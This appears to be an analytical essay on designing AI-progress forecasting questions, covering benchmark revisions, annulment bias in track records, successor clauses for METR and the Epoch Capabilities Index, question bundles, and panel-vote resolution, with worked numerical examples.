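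On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, one trader compared results on the two versions of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and nearly 36% on the new version, but an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%, so no single adjustment could convert one set of scores into the other. Another trader argued that the new results shouldn't count.

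Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, agreed that the original test should decide the answer. He planned to email its creators for a score and, if they had none, either make his best guess or leave the question unresolved. In the end, the market followed AI Digest's published figure, and traders assumed that results on the new version counted.

Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3%, then added a note after publication that the figure was now 72.6%. The note doesn't explain the increase. Traders had noticed that the leaderboard's default view showed only one category, while the question allowed any AI system, so the lower figure may have left out some kinds of system.

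The change doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6, and moved the answer into a different range on Manifold. It also raised the record to just above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks. Most of those tasks had since changed, so the comparison could easily mislead readers into thinking that AI had caught up with people.

Even the revenue question needed a ruling, because Elon Musk's AI company xAI acquired the social network X during the year, and X's income had little to do with AI. AI Digest decided to count only an estimate of xAI's AI-related revenue. Counting all of xAI's revenue would have made forecasters look even more pessimistic about AI just because of the merger.

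### Annulled questions and long horizons

Metaculus has annulled at least two questions about AI progress. One, which romeodean (2024) posted in March 2024 as *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, was about a set of METR's tests. Eight people forecast on it, and Metaculus annulled it on 1 January 2025. The other, Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, was about when AI would make better forecasts than Metaculus users. Its 185 forecasters gave a median date of August 2032.

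In both cases the published result is just "Annulled", which under Metaculus's definitions suggests a problem with the question, not a lack of information about what happened. The second annulment may have deprived some forecasters of a good score. Metaculus's own contest now shows no clear difference between the best bots and professional forecasters, so those who expected AI to catch up in the mid-2020s may have been closer than the median forecast.

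Long-range questions face the same risk for longer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* argues that, in general, ambiguity is harder to avoid over longer periods because the world has more time to change in ways the question didn't cover. Metaculus also has a question about when AI will score at least 1.5 on RE-Bench, with an estimate of November 2027. If testers keep running only five of the seven tasks, someone will have to decide whether a partial result is enough to resolve the question.

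Short-lived benchmarks are also a problem for AGI-date questions that include them in their definition of AGI. Metaculus's main AGI-date question, for example, relies on MMLU and APPS. Both are fixed sets of problems, so people can still use them after a leaderboard closes. The greater risk is that nobody will run them, which was already a problem in early 2025. By the 2030s, when the median forecaster expects AGI, Metaculus may have to commission the tests itself or accept newer ones instead.

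### How annulment can bias a track record

Annulling questions when a test is withdrawn can make a track record unfair as well as shorter, because tests don't disappear at random. Developers often replace a benchmark because models have become too good at it, as OpenAI did when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, though contamination and faulty tasks were also part of the reason.

In an invented example, Maya and Tom forecast whether the best score on each of ten benchmarks will be at least 80% on 31 December. Maya gives a 60% chance for every benchmark, and Tom gives 30%. If none of the benchmarks were withdrawn or revised, the best score would be at least 80% on six of them, so Maya's forecasts would be exactly right on average.

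Now suppose that the owners of four of the six fast-moving benchmarks withdraw them in November, because models are about to solve them. Nobody publishes a December score, and the platform annuls those four questions. Only two "yes" answers and four "no" answers remain. The table gives each person's average Brier score, where lower is better:

| What happens to the ten questions | Maya (60%) | Tom (30%) |
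|---|---|---|
| All ten count | 0.240 | 0.330 |
| The platform annuls four that would have been "yes" | 0.293 | 0.223 |
| The platform treats those four as 90% "yes" | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Annulment reverses the ranking, so Tom now looks like the better forecaster even though he underestimated AI progress. Anyone studying the platform's record would see that only a third of the remaining questions resolved "yes" and might conclude that people like Maya expect too much of AI.

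Leaving withdrawn questions unscored also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for entering the probability of "yes" among scored questions, here two out of six, or 33%. If Maya foresees the withdrawals, she will do best by entering 33% even though she still believes 60%. Her published forecast would then mix her view of AI with her view of how long benchmarks last.

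The bias is reversed when a question can resolve "yes" as soon as a system passes the mark. If six systems pass by the summer and the owners then withdraw all the other tests, only the six "yes" answers count. Maya scores 0.16 and Tom 0.49, and someone who had said 99% every time would beat both. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are "yes" and annulment. AI Digest's persuasion question accidentally became such a question. An early high rating would have counted as "yes", but after OpenAI dropped the category, AI Digest wouldn't resolve the question "no".

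In Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, traders choose the quarter in which a model will reach 95%, and the market becomes void if anyone substantially modifies or discontinues the benchmark. OSWorld changed so much in 2025 that this could easily happen before a model reaches 95%. None of the four answers is "not this year", so a trader who correctly expects slow progress can't win.

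Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* depends on OpenAI choosing to publish scores, and resolves as ambiguous if no results for 2026 appear. If OpenAI were more likely to publish a high score than a low one, forecasters who expected little progress would be less likely to get credit when they were right.

Platforms can reduce the bias by resolving an unclear question to a probability. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this when an event has partly or arguably happened. For example, a market might resolve as 75% "yes". In the last row of the table, the platform judges that each withdrawn test had a 90% chance of ending the year above the mark. Maya is ahead again, and her score is close to what it would have been if the tests had not been withdrawn.

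The 90% is somebody's opinion, and a forecaster who can guess it in advance gains an advantage that has nothing to do with AI. Annulment avoids that judgement, but on a betting market it can still cost people money. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* explains that someone with a single bet just gets their stake back, while someone who has traded across several related markets can lose heavily if only some of them are cancelled. For example, a trader might bet that OSWorld scores will be high and hedge with a bet on slow progress elsewhere. If the platform cancels the OSWorld market and progress elsewhere then turns out to be fast, the trader loses the second bet and has no winnings from the first to offset the loss.

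## How can near-term questions be written to last and to matter?

Question writers can settle many of these disputes before anyone forecasts by stating what will happen to the question if the test, its publisher or its rules change. The extra clauses make a question slower to read, and some give more power to the person who resolves it. They also can't make an unimportant score matter, so writers need other kinds of question too.

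### Freezing the test or refreshing it

The simplest way to protect a question from changes to its benchmark is to name one version. Epoch AI dates its versions of FrontierMath, so a question could specify the version of 28 February 2025, and later corrections would not change the answer.

However, a frozen test keeps its mistakes, and its tasks have more time to leak into training data. Testers may also stop running it once a newer version exists, as happened with OSWorld.

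Other benchmarks regularly add new problems, which makes memorised answers less useful. One is LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The LEAP panel forecast the best score on its "Hard" section, and the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Systems may do worse on later sets, but the question can no longer resolve below 33%.

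If a question counts the best score from any quarter's set, luck or an easy set can inflate the result. Suppose a system solves 30% of problems on average and each quarterly set has 40 problems. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, so the best of four quarterly scores will average about 37%. Question writers can avoid this by naming one quarter in advance or by averaging all four, though an average takes longer to reflect a new model.

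### Who runs the test, and with what

A question can name a benchmark and still leave open how it will be run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison of four popular software libraries for testing models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the libraries used different prompt wording and different values for "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The same model scored between 74% and 80%, depending on the configuration.

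A question can remove this variation by naming one tester, but the answer then depends on how busy that tester is. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, and its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models without a measurement. AI Digest's survey for 2026 therefore lets the resolver count a model released in 2026 even if its results appear after the year ends. A fixed grace period of a month would also allow for late results, and would leave less to the resolver's discretion.

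A question needs a fallback source in case the tester stops work altogether, and that source has to measure the same thing as the first. For example, the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* include an 11% score for o3-mini on FrontierMath, while OpenAI had reported 32%. Switching from Epoch AI's figures to OpenAI's would have nearly tripled the model's score without any change in the model.

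Some question writers use expert judgement as a fallback. A 2019 question about a school mathematics exam could also resolve "yes" if a council of experts was 95% sure that a competent laboratory could build a system that would pass. This lets the question resolve even if nobody runs the test, but it brings back personal judgement.

Rules on tools and spending need similar care. The 2026 survey, like the previous one, requires that an AI system cost no more to run than paying people for the same result. To set the limit, the resolver ranks the problems by what people would charge to solve them. Suppose ten problems would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and the AI solves six. The six cheapest cost $210 together. The resolver then adds $60, the highest cost among those six, for each of the four failures, which brings the limit to $450.

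The rule stops a company from setting a record with computing that costs more than hiring people would. But the resolver needs to know the costs of both the people and the AI, and may have to estimate them.

### Successor clauses in the 2026 survey

One of the survey's questions is how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling. The Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a copy of that question. The resolver takes the latest record-setting model and the other record-setters from the twelve months before its release, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of that line. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the latest record-setter, one trader estimated 3.7 months from seven models. A line through several models is less sensitive to one odd measurement than the year-end record would be.

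METR was already running short of hard tasks, so the rules require the resolver to use a new task set if METR releases a "clear successor" with comparable difficulty at the same task length.

The clause became important on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's measurements on longer tasks. The update also added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Without the clause, the resolver might have had to rely on measurements above 16 hours that METR considered unreliable.

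"Comparable difficulty" is still hard to define. The old set had few very long tasks to compare with the new ones. If the more open-ended tasks count towards the time horizon, a ten-hour task in the new set may also be harder for AI than a ten-hour task in the old one.

Small differences could decide who wins. Suppose the record rises steadily from 5 hours to 45 hours in a year. It then doubles 3.17 times, or once every 3.8 months. If the later model scores 36 hours on the new tasks instead, the record doubles 2.85 times, or once every 4.2 months. These two answers fall in different ranges on Manifold, where traders at one point gave each of the four ranges below 4.5 months a 17% or 18% chance.

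A cut of 20% is realistic, since METR corrected its estimates for recent models by up to that much in March. Its software had been adding an unintended penalty when it fitted the curves (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

A stricter clause could accept the new tasks only if METR ran at least three older record-setters on them and their time horizons stayed within, say, 25% of the old figures. Forecasters would then know what "comparable" meant. But METR might see no need for that test and never run it, and the question would then fail.

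The survey also asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revised scores normally count under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* If the revisions "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust the new scores to match the old ones or declare the question ambiguous. Eli Lifland has the final say on both questions.

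These rules cover almost any change, but forecasters can't tell in advance which option Lifland would choose. For some changes, a formula could replace his judgement. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI says it may revisit these reference points. If it changed them to 0 and 100, a new score of 120 would equal 130 + 20 × 1.2 = 154 on the old scale. The question could include this conversion and keep the "ambiguous" option for changes that no formula can undo.

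### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

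Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark can be used to link those benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its capability is ln(9)/0.1 = 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and ln(4)/0.1 = 14 points below the hard test's, so the two tests are 36 points apart. If a second model has taken only the easy test and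 a third only the hard one, and both score 50%, the third is 36 points more capable.

The scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes, so the method estimates everything together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single number works fairly well because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different categories.

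The index can outlast any single test because it has no maximum and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. By June 2026, it included 41 benchmarks. But it depends on a steady supply of harder ones. Epoch AI gives a model a score only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%, so a model that got above 90% on every benchmark would have no score.

Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI estimates all scores together, so new results for one model can slightly change the others. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had done well on them yet. The top model's score depends heavily on those benchmarks, so the score that settles the survey question may be among the least stable. Epoch AI has also replaced the least-squares method in the 2025 paper with a Bayesian one, which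 gives a range of plausible values for each model. A question should therefore specify whether it uses the score on a particular day or the latest revision.

### What an index point means

Epoch AI says the absolute values of its index are meaningless in isolation. They are more concrete when translated into expected benchmark scores. In the *Interpreting ECI* data, GPT-5 at medium effort had an index value of 150 and scored 87% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 25% on FrontierMath. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an index value of 130 scored 7% and 1% on the same tests. But these FrontierMath results were graded with the old answer key, which contained errors, and errors in the component tests affect the index too.

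Gains on the index can also be converted into time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At the 15.5 points a year Cotra used for her forecast, the time horizon would double 3.1 times a year, or about every 3.9 months. This conversion can help check whether someone's forecasts are consistent, but it only translates one test-based measure into another.

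*General capability* makes a more basic objection by comparing the index to IQ. The difference between IQs of 115 and 130 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 85 and 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. Epoch AI intends equal steps on its index to be equally impressive, but acknowledges that their practical effects may differ.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee. Someone who had correctly forecast the top index score would still not have known that no model met this standard.

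*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to make the index more meaningful by splitting it into four axes and adding human scores for comparison. It finds that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but that human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence". If the trend continues, AI would overtake the top human groups on fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. However, four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups slightly differently, which moved the dates by anywhere from a few months to years. The answer to a question about when AI will pass human experts on this scale could therefore depend on which run the resolver used.

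Questions about whether AI progress will suddenly speed up may be hard to resolve reliably with the index. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in speed within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. If an acceleration has a 20% chance of happening and the method always detects it, only about 40% of detected accelerations will be real (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)).

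In the actual data, the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024, on the paper's original scale. That is a 1.95-fold increase, so a question with a twofold threshold would have narrowly resolved "no".

### Bundles of questions

A writer can ask several overlapping questions about the same subject instead of combining benchmarks into one score. Sempere recommends this approach and cites *Future Indices*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The questions might use different definitions of AGI or measure different aspects of one broad development. An index summarizing the answers can capture a vague idea better than any single imperfect question.

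A bundle also survives the loss of one test. If each of five benchmarks has a 20% chance of disappearing before the deadline, and the losses are independent, at least three will remain 94% of the time. The losses won't be independent, though, because fast progress can make several benchmarks obsolete at once. A question about revenue or working hours therefore protects the bundle better than another coding test.

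An index that combines several questions depends on how its writers weight the answers. Simply counting the results that beat the forecast can exaggerate how much faster progress was than people expected. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, five of the seven results for the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern exceeded the median forecast, but the RE-Bench and FrontierMath results were only slightly higher. Without those two, three results were above the median forecast and two were below. Writers should choose the weights before the results are known, and publish the separate answers alongside the index.

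Sempere points out that bundles take more work to write and resolve, and that very similar questions are dull to forecast. Some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", stay ambiguous however many questions a bundle contains.

### Revenue, working hours and productivity

Writers can make questions matter more by asking what people do with AI. Sempere noticed that many AI questions had little connection to any decision. His examples from Metaculus' AI progress tournament include questions about the number of papers on language processing, software's share of the American economy, and the price of graphics chips. He suggests asking instead how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own AI safety grants, though he admits such questions might work less well on a forecasting platform.

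Revenue has no upper limit, and memorised answers can't raise it. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which should make its revenue easier to check because listed companies publish audited accounts. But revenue can be hard to interpret when companies invest in and buy from each other. Sempere imagines an AI company that raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft, then spends it on their chips and data centres. People who write questions about revenue have to specify whether such sales count.

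The share of working hours that AI assists is a closer measure of its effect on ordinary jobs. In LEAP's early waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. But an hour counts as assisted whether or not AI made the worker faster. If the work done in that 18% of hours would have taken a third longer without AI, workers produce 6% more in the same total hours, but if AI saved no time, they produce nothing extra. A question about assisted hours therefore needs a second question about how much time AI saves.

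Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. It also cites an internal survey in which Anthropic employees gave an average of 4 times. The update's own median estimate is 2 times. A question about "the productivity gain from AI" would be almost useless unless it named one of these methods.

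A controlled experiment can provide a clearer answer. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

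METR could repeat the task with each new model, and people could forecast the next result. But the pilot covered one task and compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much either model would help someone who had been working without AI. Reusing the same task would also risk contamination, because participants or models could learn the solution.

Questions can also cover work that software can't grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Forecasters could predict whether METR's staff will judge at least one such design useful by the end of 2027. The answer would depend on the staff's opinion, but it might reveal more about AI's ability to do research than a few extra points on a coding test. To make the judgment fairer, the staff could assess AI and human designs without knowing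 which were which.

### Settling a question by vote

LEAP uses intersubjective resolution for subjects that no practical test covers. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived if more than half of its panellists agree that a system meets the definition. This method would still work if every current benchmark disappeared.

The panel has to last, though. The institute plans to run LEAP through 2028, but one LEAP question needs a vote at the end of 2030, and the AGI question extends to 2100. These questions need a fallback as much as leaderboard questions do, perhaps a new panel with the same recruitment rules.

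Forecasts about votes are also easy to misunderstand. In November 2025, the institute mistakenly reported the vote shares panellists expected for its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the chances of the scenarios themselves. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. A footnote gave a third version, the probability that the panel would choose each scenario.

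The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of votes for "rapid" can differ. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then (0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.1), or about 28%. A panellist who has the same expectations about the panel but forecasts a 23% share must think rapid progress has only about a 16% chance.

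The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute used squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the average, 28% in this example. Under absolute error, the panellist would have done best to answer 10%, because they think this share of votes is 77% likely.

By early December, the institute had corrected the report. It also agreed to make clear that panellists were choosing the closest of three descriptions. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower option.

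The correction made the report accurate, but it couldn't show which question each person thought they were answering. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The results for this question are therefore uncertain even with the corrected wording, though the report's other findings don't depend on them.

The institute had a reasonable motive for asking about votes, because it can count them in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. It would be safer to ask panellists both how likely they think each scenario is and how likely it is that more than half the panel will choose it. The institute could score only the second answer, but the first would show what panellists believe about the scenarios. LEAP's later AGI question takes the second form, so its 80% is a probability, though of a vote result.

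Sempere describes a related shortcut, asking forecasters what another group will predict a year later. Organisers can then score forecasts about a distant event quickly, but they have to run a second survey, and the first group can score well by predicting the second group's mistakes.

### A weak question, rewritten

Suppose someone had asked in March 2025, "What will be the best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2025?" This question leaves most of the important choices to whoever resolves it, even though it sounds precise. The table shows how a writer could improve the question.

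| Added rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Use Tiers 1–3 in the version dated 28 February 2025. | The resolver switches to a harder section or a revised answer key. |
| Count only scores that Epoch AI measures, with the settings it was using when the question opened. | A company's 32% competes with Epoch AI's 11% for the same model, or a software upgrade raises every score. |
| Allow one final answer per problem. The model may run code but not search the internet. | A grader picks the best of many attempts, or the model finds a paper that lets it skip the work. |
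| Include models on public release by 31 December, if Epoch AI publishes their scores by 31 January. | A delay in testing hides the best model. |
| If Epoch AI stops running the test, use its highest published score, provided it is from October or later. Otherwise, annul the question. | The resolver has to choose between a very old score and a different test. |
| If a developer has seen some of the solutions, and its model scores over 20 points higher on those problems than on the rest, use the score on the rest. | Memorised answers set the record. |
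| Let forecasters draw a curve from 0% to 100%. | Scores pass the top answer range months before the deadline. |
| Ask a second question at the same time, which resolves on corrected scores if Epoch AI revises the answer key by the end of 2026. | Forecasters mistake errors in the test for slow progress in AI. |

Under the last rule, forecasters would have learned in June 2026 that errors in the answer key explained much of the low score of 40.7%. But they would have had to make two forecasts instead of one, and the second would have been void if Epoch AI had found nothing to correct.

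The 20-point rule is deliberately loose because, with only 53 withheld solutions to compare against, a stricter rule would sometimes penalize a model for bad luck.

These rules make the question easier to resolve, but they don't show that FrontierMath is worth forecasting. To check that, the writer could ask a few forecasters how likely they think AGI is by 2030 if the score ends above 60%, and how likely if it ends below 30%. If nearly all of them give the same probability in both cases, a writer interested in AGI would do better to choose a different question.
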